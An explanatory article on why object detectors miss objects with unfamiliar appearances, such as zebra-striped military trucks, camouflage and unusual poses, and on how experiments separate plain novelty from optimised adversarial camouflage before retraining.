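# Unfamiliar Appearances as a Cause of Failure in Vision Systems, and How Retraining Removes It

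## What a detector learns from its training images

In June 2026, pictures emerged of Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes on roads in Russian-held Ukraine. A person can still recognize them as trucks, but specialists quoted in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* thought the paint could confuse the image-recognition software of Ukrainian drones.

A vision system usually contains an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class name and a confidence score. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians, and ecologists use them to sort pictures from wildlife cameras. Every detector learns from example images, and it can fail on an object that looks unlike any of the examples, even when they cover that kind of object well. New paint, a covering or an unusual pose can make an object look this different. Such a change is called a novel appearance.

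The usual remedy is retraining, or further training on images that include the new look. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that retraining for the striped trucks would take thousands of such images, after which the Russians could change the paint and the cycle would start again. The remaining questions are why a new look causes errors when the object underneath is the same, and how completely and quickly retraining removes them.

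### From labelled boxes to a trained model

To prepare the training images, annotators draw a rectangle by hand around each object of interest and label it with a class name from a fixed list. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that the algorithm learns by itself to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with these labels.

A detector learns by repeated correction. It is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each training image it produces boxes and class names, and a second function, the loss, measures how far these are from the annotator's. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of how detectors cope with changed conditions, write the loss as a sum of two terms, one for wrong names and one for badly placed boxes. The training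 program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and moves on to the next few images. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained detectors for automated driving with up to 50,000 of these rounds, using eight images in each.

Most projects start with a model already trained on a large general collection of images and continue training it on a small collection of their own, a step known as fine-tuning. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a detector for 15 types of military vehicle on only 360 images, 24 of each type.

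The loss is computed only on the training images. Training keeps any association that lowers the loss on those images, even if it would not hold for trucks photographed somewhere else or painted differently. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that a detector learns to ignore the background and every object outside its class list, as well as to find the objects on the list.

### Scores and thresholds

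After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the detector processes each new image in stages. It first turns the pixels into features, which are numerical summaries of each part of the image. It then proposes regions that may hold an object, and finally assigns each region a class name and adjusts the edges of its box. Some designs propose and name regions in one step. Deshmukh and colleagues write the result for an image x as a set of triples (b, c, s), where b is a box, c a class name and s a confidence score between 0 and 1.

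Hugging Face's guide *Object Detection Leaderboard* describes a detector's confidence score as the probability, according to the model, that the object belongs to the named class. This estimate is itself an output of the trained model, and training does not guarantee that detections scored 0.9 will be right nine times in ten on images unlike the training images.

To turn these scores into a yes or a no, the operator sets a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. The right threshold depends on whether missed objects or false alarms are worse. The detector for British mammals in *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.62, which best balances missed animals against false alarms, but its developers suggest 0.75 to 0.85 for users who cannot tolerate false alarms. For cars, Feifel and colleagues call avoiding missed pedestrians the main objective,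 though they concede that too many false boxes would also disrupt the driving.

Lowering the threshold recovers only objects that have a low-scoring box, and some objects have no box. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) compares ways of turning box scores into an alarm, the simplest of which takes the highest score in the image. Its examples include pictures with real smoke and a final score of 0.00, where lowering the threshold would not help.

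### Miss rate and mAP

An evaluator measures a detector by running it on labelled test images and comparing its predicted boxes with the annotators' boxes. A predicted box rarely matches the annotator's box to the pixel, so the evaluator divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. Under a common rule, a predicted box is correct if it has the right class name and an IoU of at least 0.5, and each real object can match only one box.

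The miss rate is the share of real objects for which the detector reports no correct box. A truck counts as a miss if it has no box or if its box is labeled "bus".

Suppose, as an invented example, that a set of test images contains five trucks and that a detector produces six boxes, all with the name "truck". Four are correct, two sit on other things, and one truck has no box. Ranked by confidence, with running totals, they look like this:

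| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/5 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/5 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| 0.40 | yes | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.20 | no | 4/6 | 4/5 |

Precision is the share of the boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the real trucks found so far. At a threshold of 0.5, four boxes remain and three are correct, so the detector misses two of the five trucks, a miss rate of 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduces the miss rate to 20%. Raising it to 0.8 increases the miss rate to 60% but eliminates the false alarms.

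The miss rates of real detectors change just as much with the threshold. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose model, missed 5.5% of the pedestrians with no threshold, 18.9% at 0.25, 27.5% at 0.5 and 51.3% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, which its developers had trained for pedestrians, missed only 1.2% with no threshold and 10.8% at 0.75. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and comparing miss rates at different thresholds is of very little use.

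Researchers use average precision to summarise the whole table in a figure that does not depend on one threshold. Each of the five trucks contributes the best precision available at its level of recall or any higher one: 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, and 0 for the truck that never received a box. The mean of these values is 0.72, or 72 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes. Many evaluators also repeat the calculation with ten IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95 and average the results, which gives higher scores to boxes that fit tightly.

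An mAP score is meaningful only for the images it was measured on. The largest of the fast detectors in *GTR* (2026) reaches 59.4 on COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs. The detector that Stein and colleagues fine-tuned scored 86.6 on their own test images of military vehicles, but the higher score is not evidence that it is the better detector.

The two measures can also respond very differently to the same fault. Suppose someone paints stripes on the truck that scored 0.90 in the five-truck example, and its score drops to 0.45 while nothing else changes. At a threshold of 0.5, the miss rate rises from 40% to 60%, but average precision falls only from 72 to 68, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table fell by half, average precision would not change, but a system with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss every truck. Anyone who repairs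 a detector in service needs the miss rate at the threshold in use, but much of the research literature gives only mAP.

Neither measure accounts for how serious a particular miss is. Feifel and colleagues object that standard pedestrian scores can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car, so they count large, unobstructed pedestrians separately.

### The training distribution, and what lies outside it

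A model's training distribution is the range of images from which its training examples came, along with their relative frequencies. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) formally describes the images, boxes and labels of a training set as draws from an unknown joint distribution. It is unknown because nobody can write down every way a truck might look in a photograph. Developers have only a sample, and they hope it resembles what the detector will encounter. The frequencies matter too. If one training image in ten thousand shows a striped truck, stripes contribute almost nothing to the loss.

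An input is out of distribution if inputs like it appear rarely or never in the training distribution. Humphreys applies the term to the striped trucks. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his group, the Radionavigation Laboratory in Austin, explains that such trucks are unlikely to appear in training data.

Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. A joint distribution of images x and labels y splits into p(x), which describes how often each kind of image occurs, and p(y|x), which gives the correct label for an image. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the textbook example of a model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Painting stripes on trucks also changes p(x), because images of striped trucks used to be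 almost non-existent. The correct label is still "truck", and Humphreys remarks that a human can easily detect the disguise.

The problem looks repairable because p(y|x) has not changed. A detector that had learned p(y|x) correctly for every possible image would not suffer from covariate shift. Real detectors learn an approximation that fits images like those in the training set and may be badly wrong for others. Since striped trucks are still labelled as trucks, the new images don't contradict what the detector learned before, and a single function could in principle label both plain and striped trucks correctly.

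Stein and colleagues trained a detector only on images of vehicles without camouflage. It scored 86.6 mAP on test images of such vehicles, but 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage (a covering that also hides heat and other signatures). Most of the vehicles remained clearly visible in the close-up photographs, so the difficulty lay more in telling one type from another than in finding them. The 30-point drop does not isolate the effect of appearance, because the 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles show different scenes from the 190 plain ones, and branches and nets hide parts of a vehicle as well as changing its look.

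Two other problems often go by the same name. One is what researchers call semantic shift, where an object belongs to a class that the detector never learned. According to *FindMeIfYouCan*, the detector may then ignore the object or label it as a known class with a score above the threshold. Ignoring it is often right, as with De Cubber's example of a detector for military buses, which should not detect school buses. If the operator wants the new object found, someone has to add a class to the detector's list, whereas a striped truck needs only new pictures labeled with an existing class.

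Whether an object counts as a new appearance or a new class depends on the detector's list of classes. A newly released truck model is a new appearance for a detector with the single class "truck", but a new class for one that distinguishes truck models.

The other problem is poor image quality, where the object looks the same as before but the picture of it is worse. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests detectors for this separately, with blur, noise, compression, fog and frost at five levels of severity. Formally, this is usually covariate shift too, because the correct label stays the same. But poor image quality affects everything in the frame rather than one kind of object, and a cleaner lens or a better camera may fix it, whereas no camera will fix the problem of striped paint. Severe blur can also remove so much detail that a person couldn't name the object either.

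Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Much of the research on "out-of-distribution detection" uses the term only for new classes of object. *COOkeD* (2025) does this, and counts known objects with a changed look as in distribution on the ground that a classifier should handle them. A zebra-striped truck is then in distribution, though Humphreys would call it out of distribution, and a tool built to flag out-of-distribution inputs may not be designed to flag it.

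Stripes can cause errors simply because the training images lack them. An optimised attack, by contrast, is a pattern that someone computes by searching for whatever lowers or changes a model's output.

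## How an unfamiliar appearance produces an error

Training keeps any feature that lowers the loss, so a detector trained mostly on images of plain green trucks will probably rely partly on green paint.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a rule that works on test images resembling the training images but fails on images that differ systematically. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with this layout, but it did no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training images equally well, and so would a count of white pixels, since the moons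 were smaller.

Photographs contain many regularities of this sort. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier (a model that names a whole image without drawing boxes) can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Another model seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had partly learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. It did worse than expected on scans from new hospitals.

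Networks can also classify many images from small surface patterns alone. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fit together, on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The right class was among the network's five best guesses 70.0% of the time, against 92.9% for ResNet-50, an ordinary network of similar design. When small patches are enough to classify images this well, training puts little pressure on a network to learn whole shapes.

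### A truck with two features

An invented example shows how a new coat of paint turns into a miss. Suppose a detector uses only two features, each between 0 and 1: how truck-like the shape is, and how closely the paint matches the usual paint. It computes

score = sigmoid(3 × shape + 4 × paint − 4)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

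| Object | Shape | Paint | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal truck | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Repainted truck | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Green shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the software detects the normal truck but misses the repainted one, even though the repainted truck's shape feature is still at its maximum. The shed scores higher than the repainted truck, so an operator who lowers the threshold to 0.25 to detect that truck also gets a false detection of the shed.

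If the training images contained only normal trucks and empty fields, weights of 7 for shape and 0 for paint would have given the same scores on all of them as weights of 3 and 4, and therefore the same loss. With 7 and 0, paint has no effect on the score, and a repainted truck gets 0.95. But the training images provided no evidence for preferring those weights. Only images that show the shape without the usual paint, or the paint without the shape, could provide it, such as the images used in retraining.

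The example also shows why failures can seem sudden. The score falls smoothly as the paint changes. A truck that keeps half its usual paint value scores 0.73 and is still detected, and the score reaches 0.5 when a quarter of the value remains. Someone who sees only the boxes above the threshold notices no change until the truck's box disappears.

A real detector has far more than two features, and they rarely correspond to anything as simple as "paint". But its last step often uses similar arithmetic.

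### Missed, misnamed or confidently wrong

When the detector gives the right class too low a score, it draws a box with the wrong label if another class scores high enough, and no box otherwise.

Most classifiers convert their raw class scores into confidences with the softmax function, which divides e^f for each class, where f is the raw score, by the sum of these terms over all classes. The confidences add up to 1, so any confidence the correct class loses goes to the others. Detectors can give every object class a low score and leave the object unreported, because some include "background" as a class and others apply a separate sigmoid to each class. Most experiments on unfamiliar appearances use classifiers, which must choose one of their classes. These experiments measure how often the classifier chooses the wrong class, but not whether a detector would have missed the object or mislabeled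 it.

A model can also give a wrong name with high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type, can be highly confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. A ReLU network consists of linear steps and units that replace negative numbers with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

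Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outward in a straight line. Because the number of regions is finite, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, each class score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class with the highest rate increases its lead over the others without limit, so its softmax confidence approaches 1. Under a mild condition on the weights, this happens for almost every starting point, whether or not any training image lay in that direction.

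Hein and his co-authors point out that the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Their measurements on ordinary images are less extreme. A network for classifying images into ten classes of animals and vehicles had a mean top confidence of 0.95 on its own kind of test image, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, 0.74 on classrooms, and 0.83 on smoothed random noise. A network with no basis for favouring any class would give each of the ten a confidence of 0.10.

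These figures show that a high score is poor evidence that an object looks familiar. They are not error rates for repainted vehicles, because house numbers and classrooms belong to none of the ten classes.

### Texture, and the argument about it

Geirhos and colleagues ran the best-known test of how much real networks depend on surface appearance. They took pictures from 16 everyday categories and used software to lay one object's texture over another's shape, making 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose a category. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, while 77.9% of ResNet-50's matched the texture. For three other networks, the texture share was between 57% and 83%.

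They also restyled ImageNet to look like randomly chosen paintings, which removed the usual textures but mostly kept the shapes. A ResNet-50 trained on the original images had the right class among its five best guesses for 92.9% of original images, but only 16.4% of restyled ones. The same architecture reached 79.0% on restyled images when it was trained on them, so most of the loss came from the training images, not the architecture.

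Later researchers have found serious problems with the cat-and-elephant test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test gave texture an unfair advantage because the software applied the borrowed texture to the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled images did, which supports the criticism about backgrounds.

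*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the images are hard for anyone to recognise. When standard convolutional networks could answer with any of their 1,000 classes, they named the shape correctly in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The published percentages leave out all other answers, so a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right receives the same shape score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

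Burgert and colleagues removed visual cues instead of making them conflict. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of parts. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | Pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 100 | 76 |
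| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 92 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 95 | 62 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93 | 97 | 65 |
| CLIP ViT | 95 | 98 | 76 |

ResNet-50 depended most on the shapes of small parts, while the newer models, ConvNeXtV2 and CLIP, come close to people on every measure. ConvNeXtV2 belongs to the same general family of networks as ResNet-50, and CLIP learned from images paired with captions. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and Kim and colleagues think the method does not fully account for fine texture.

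Stripes on a truck could cause errors under either explanation, because they replace the familiar surface and add strong edges that cut across the real edges of doors and panels. Smoothing removes a texture without adding a misleading one, so the mild losses in the table probably understate the errors a bold new pattern can cause.

The dependence also varies with the subject. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture substantially reduced performance on all five datasets, and removing colour also reduced it. Many of those images show whole scenes such as fields or residential areas, which differ mainly in surface pattern, so the result may not carry over to vehicles seen from above. But a drone's detector may not rely on shape even though a model for everyday photographs does.

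### Unusual poses

Unlike paint, an unusual pose changes an object's outline and leaves its surface alone. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues rendered 3D models of 30 objects found around roads, such as school buses and traffic lights, against plain grey. The classifier Inception-v3 named 83% of the images correctly when the objects were in ordinary upright views. When the researchers rotated and moved the objects at random, it named only 3.09% of the images correctly for the median object. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly classified pose was typically enough to produce an error.

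The 3% figure is a share of all possible poses, most of which never occur on a road. The random positions also placed many objects far from the camera, where they looked small, and the classifier did best on close objects. Wrong answers had a median confidence of 0.21, against 0.41 for right answers, so a confidence threshold would remove many of the errors, but not all. Even with confidence above 0.7, the classifier mislabeled the 30 objects as 797 different classes.

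Alcorn and colleagues then tested YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs, on images that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. YOLOv3 got 75.5% of them wrong. This is the most relevant result for detectors, though it covers only the 13 objects whose classes appeared in both models' training sets.

Abbas and Deny repeated the experiment with 38 newer classifiers in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023). They rendered 17 objects, turned each around one axis at a time, and compared accuracy on these views with accuracy on views within 10 degrees of upright. They chose objects that an ordinary network recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so the objects themselves were not difficult. Every classifier was less accurate on the turned objects, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, with a mean of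 29.5. Accuracy was lowest at turns of 90 degrees. The best classifier, trained on 300 million images, mistook a tank on its end for a shield.

The problem was smaller on real photographs. Abbas and Deny used photographs that people had taken while walking around household objects, and the mean drop was 5.2 points compared with photographs of the same kinds of objects in mostly standard views. They suggest the drop was smaller because people with cameras don't reach the oddest angles. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for most uses, but it doesn't cover cases like an overturned truck.

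Combined changes reduced accuracy more than single ones. When Abbas and Deny turned the objects around all three axes and also changed their size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most of the classifiers, the chance of being right after both changes was close to the product of the chances after each. By this rule, a model that correctly classifies 80% of images with unusual angles and 80% with unusual sizes would correctly classify 64% of images with both. Abbas and Deny did not test paint, but if the rule also holds for it, a striped truck seen from an unusual angle would be harder to classify than a truck with only one of those changes.

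Very large training collections reduce these errors. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues) compared 962 models and found that those with more training data made fewer severe errors, even at the same overall accuracy. General-purpose models that answer questions about images have reduced these errors further. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), people and models saw a rotated object and chose between two names for it. People with unlimited time chose correctly in 98.9% of cases, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in 97.7%, and the best of five pure vision networks in 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because the experimenters had chosen nearly half of the rotated images for having fooled another network. On the remaining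 images, the best pure vision network still reached only 82%.

By 2026, researchers studying rotation had mostly moved on from naming objects to harder questions. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that current vision-language models recognise a rotated image but often cannot predict how an upright image would look after rotation. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that twelve models averaged 87.8% accuracy in telling whether an object had been turned, with the strongest close to perfect. The models had more trouble judging the angle.

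The best general models no longer have much trouble naming common objects in odd poses. A detector fine-tuned on a few hundred images to recognize a few kinds of vehicle may have much more trouble. In 2026, Stein and colleagues measured a drop of 30 mAP points on camouflaged vehicles with such a detector.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

A detector can also fail on an object that looks normal but appears in surroundings where it doesn't belong. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant from one photograph into a picture of a living room. Elephants were one of the classes the detector was trained to recognize. As they moved the elephant around the room, the detector missed it in many positions and labeled it a "chair" in another. The results for other objects changed too, including some that the elephant did not touch. The detector no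 longer found a cup and a book, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

They repeated this with 29 images, sliding a pasted object across each in steps of five pixels. Under a fairly loose criterion, the detections of the original objects changed noticeably at 20.6% of the positions. Much of that was because the pasted object blocked the original objects from view. Where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5%.

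One of their examples shows how an object's surroundings affect the score. A detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box did not change the label. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Because a rectangular box around a cat always includes some background, the features for the box do too, and each feature also draws on pixels from a wider area.

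Pasting leaves sharp artificial edges around an object, as Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, and these edges may account for part of the effect. The detectors are also eight years old. But Abbas and Deny found signs of the same dependence without pasted photographs. Their weaker classifiers lost accuracy when only the background was rotated. So if a system misses a truck with new stripes on a new kind of road, the road may have contributed to the error as well as the stripes.

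### A limit on the error

The experiments give error rates for particular models and images. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit on how much worse a model can do on new images than on old ones. It covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows a truck. For any model h from a given family of models,

error on new images ≤ error on old images + ½ d + λ

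The term λ is the lowest total error, on old images plus new ones, that any single model in the family achieves. The term d is a distance between the two sets of images. It depends on how often two models from the family disagree on the old images and how often they disagree on the new ones. Half of d is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of models in the family.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. Whenever h is wrong on a new image, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new images is at most their rate on old images plus ½ d. On old images, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

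The formula can be applied to the two-feature truck detector. The model with weights 3 and 4 makes no errors on normal trucks and empty fields, so its old error is 0. The model with weights 7 and 0 classifies both old and new trucks correctly, so λ is 0. The two models give the same output on every old image but different outputs on every repainted truck. If all the new images show repainted trucks, ½ d is 1 and the limit on the error is 100%, which is the first model's actual error. If only a fifth of the new images show repainted trucks and the rest resemble the old ones, the limit falls to 20%.

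Repainting leaves λ small because it does not change the correct label. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if old and new images follow the same labelling rule and the family contains a model that implements it. If λ were large, no model in the family could do well on both sets, and collecting more images would not help.

The formula gives only an upper limit. The model with weights 7 and 0 has the same limit of 100% but makes no errors. The formula also cannot give a useful estimate of a modern detector's actual error rate. When Ben-David and colleagues estimate d from samples, they must add a margin that grows with the flexibility of the family of models. For 10,000 images of each kind and a flexibility (VC dimension) of one million, which is low for a neural network, the margin alone is more than 100, while an error rate cannot exceed 1 (100%). The formula is still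 useful because it separates three reasons for failure: the model was already poor, the images have changed, or no single model can handle both kinds of image.

### What "far from the training data" can mean

In the most obvious geometric sense, striped trucks may be no further from the training images than an ordinary new photograph is, although the explanation so far assumes they are. An image with a million pixel values is a point in a space with a million dimensions. A common definition counts a new point as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points, meaning that some weighted average of training images reproduces it exactly, and as extrapolation otherwise.

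*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that in more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training set. For points spread evenly through a ball in n dimensions, the training set needs more than about 2^(n/2)/n examples before a new point is likely to fall inside its hull. At n = 100, that is about 11 trillion examples. Using a network's own features instead of pixels does not help much. With ten randomly chosen features from a trained network, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but this dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

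An ordinary photograph of a green truck therefore lies outside the hull, and so does one of a striped truck. If detectors recognize the green truck but fail on the striped one, being outside the hull cannot be the reason. Balestriero and his co-authors conclude that the hull is almost useless for predicting how well a model will do, and they call for better definitions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) accepts that all test images lie outside the hull but describes the extent as limited, so some images could still lie much further out than others.

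The objection does not apply to the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' limit, because that distance compares two collections of images rather than locating a single image. They also give a practical way to estimate a closely related distance without any labels, which is to train a classifier on a mix of old and new images to tell which collection each one came from. The distance is 2, its maximum, if the classifier separates them perfectly, and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Such a classifier could not tell new photographs of green trucks from old ones taken under the same conditions, even though every new photograph lies outside the hull, but it could easily pick out striped trucks.

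A large distance between the two collections does not prove that the detector will make errors. The classifier might separate them by a speck of dust on the new camera's lens, which the detector may ignore completely. In the two-feature example, the repainted truck is badly out of place because paint has a weight of 4. If that weight were 0, the truck would look just as new to a person but cause no error.

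## Telling an unfamiliar appearance from an optimised attack

A detector can fail to draw a box around a truck whether the truck has zebra stripes or a computed pattern. If the appearance is merely unfamiliar, retraining on images of it should fix the detector, and the fix lasts until the appearance changes. If the pattern is an optimised attack, retraining will probably remove its effect too, but the attacker can then compute another pattern against the retrained detector. An engineer who mistakes an attack for an unfamiliar appearance will therefore conclude too early that the problem is solved. Mistaking an unfamiliar appearance for an attack is also harmful, because the usual training against attacks lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

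Calling the striped truck "out of distribution" does not show whether an unfamiliar appearance or an optimised attack caused the detector to fail, because a computed pattern is normally just as absent from the training images as zebra stripes are. The explanation is also circular if the only evidence for the label is that the detector failed. Several tests can separate the two causes, though none is conclusive alone.

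### Checking that the look is new

The first test measures how much the new images differ from the training images, whether or not the detector made errors on them. The engineer counts the training images that show trucks with stripes or any other bold two-colour pattern. With enough new images, the engineer can also train a classifier to tell them from the training images, as Ben-David and colleagues proposed, after matching the camera, place and weather so that mainly the paint differs. The new images should include both trucks that the detector found and trucks that it missed. If both groups differ equally from the training images, that difference does not explain why the detector missed only some of the trucks.

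A detector sometimes misses an object that has been neither repainted nor attacked. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) placed ten kinds of object in simulated street scenes and sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method. In 14 of them, the detector could not find the object even without an attack. An engineer therefore needs images of the unaltered object in the same conditions before attributing a failure to its new appearance.

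### Plain paint and random patterns

A pattern far from the training images may cause misses because it is unfamiliar, but the distance doesn't show whether the pattern's design also matters. The engineer compares the suspect pattern with the usual paint, a plain unusual colour, and several random patterns of equal contrast and coverage. If the random patterns cause as many misses as the suspect pattern, its design adds nothing, but if they cause few and it causes many, its design matters. The engineer needs several random patterns because a single one might be unusually harmful by chance.

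Phute and colleagues made part of this comparison on a simulated Audi. They tested it with stock paint, random noise, three published attack patterns (CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA) and their own pattern, optimised against DETR, the detector in the test. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5. The second-to-last column is an average over nine kinds of weather seen from a fixed camera, and the last is an average over three moving cameras at noon.

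| Surface | Clear noon | Dusk | Light rain | All weather | Moving cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock paint | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Random noise | 100 | 10 | 53 | 42 | 76 |
| CAMOU | 100 | 0 | 43 | 49 | 81 |
| FCA | 100 | 0 | 98 | 24 | 81 |
| RAUCA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Their own pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

At noon, random noise had no effect on the fixed camera's score, while the optimised pattern reduced it from 100 to 0. Novelty alone cannot explain that difference. At dusk, however, noise reduced the score to 10, so an engineer testing only at dusk would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Averaged over the nine kinds of weather, noise caused 58% of the drop that the optimised pattern caused. With moving cameras, noise did slightly more harm than the optimised pattern.

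CAMOU did no more harm than noise on average, although its designers had optimised it to hide vehicles. They had optimised it against a different detector, and a pattern may act as little more than an unusual paint job on a detector it was not made for. The camera stood still, so each weather score comes from nearly the same picture repeated, which probably explains why so many of these scores are close to 0 or 100.

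*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) matches the colours more closely. Its patterns resemble splinter camouflage, with irregular cells in a few fixed colours. The optimisation changes only the layout of the cells, and the control patterns have the same colours and number of cells in a random layout. On computer-generated people wearing the patterns as clothes, average precision was between 59 and 70 with random layouts and between 26 and 29 with optimised ones. Optimising the layout alone therefore lowered average precision by 32 to 43 points, depending on the colours. The experiment has no score for the same people in ordinary clothes, so it cannot show how much the random patterns reduced precision.

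On ordinary photographs, where the patterns were squares pasted onto people, the optimised layouts lowered scores by only 2 to 6 points more than the random ones. A pasted square also hides part of the person, whatever its pattern. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, measured this effect by pasting plain grey squares onto about half the people in a test set and at random places in the images. Average precision fell from 59 to 52. In their simplest experiment, optimised squares lowered average precision by a further 10 points, averaged across the original detector and retrained versions of it.

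Random or plain patterns can have anywhere from none to all of the effect of an optimised pattern, depending on the light, the viewpoint and how the pattern covers the object. No general percentage would be useful, so the controls have to be tested under the same conditions as the failure.

A field trial without these controls is hard to interpret. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered a Peugeot 307 in film printed with a pattern optimised against YOLOv3, an older detector. They ran six newer or different detectors on 394 photographs of the car with and without the film, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

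| Detector | Miss rate without film (%) | Miss rate with film (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| YOLO11 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| RT-DETR | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| SSD | 14.1 | 12.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6 | 10.4 |

In simulation, the pattern raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 28.8% to 59.5%. Its effect on the real car was far smaller. In evening light, YOLOv5 missed the car in only 7.6% of the photographs. Di and colleagues suggest that printing the pattern, changes in light and applying the pattern to a differently shaped car weakened the attack.

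The study did not test a plain or randomly patterned film, so the extra misses could come from the optimised design or from the car's unfamiliar appearance. The film had a larger effect on YOLO detectors, which is consistent with its pattern being optimised against YOLOv3, but older YOLO versions may handle any odd paint less well. The photographs with and without the film were also taken about a week apart, and different conditions may explain why two detectors missed the car less often with the film on. In drone pictures, detectors labelled the car a "snowboard", a "cell phone" and a "bottle". Few familiar parts, such as wheels, are visible from above, so a random pattern might have caused similar errors.

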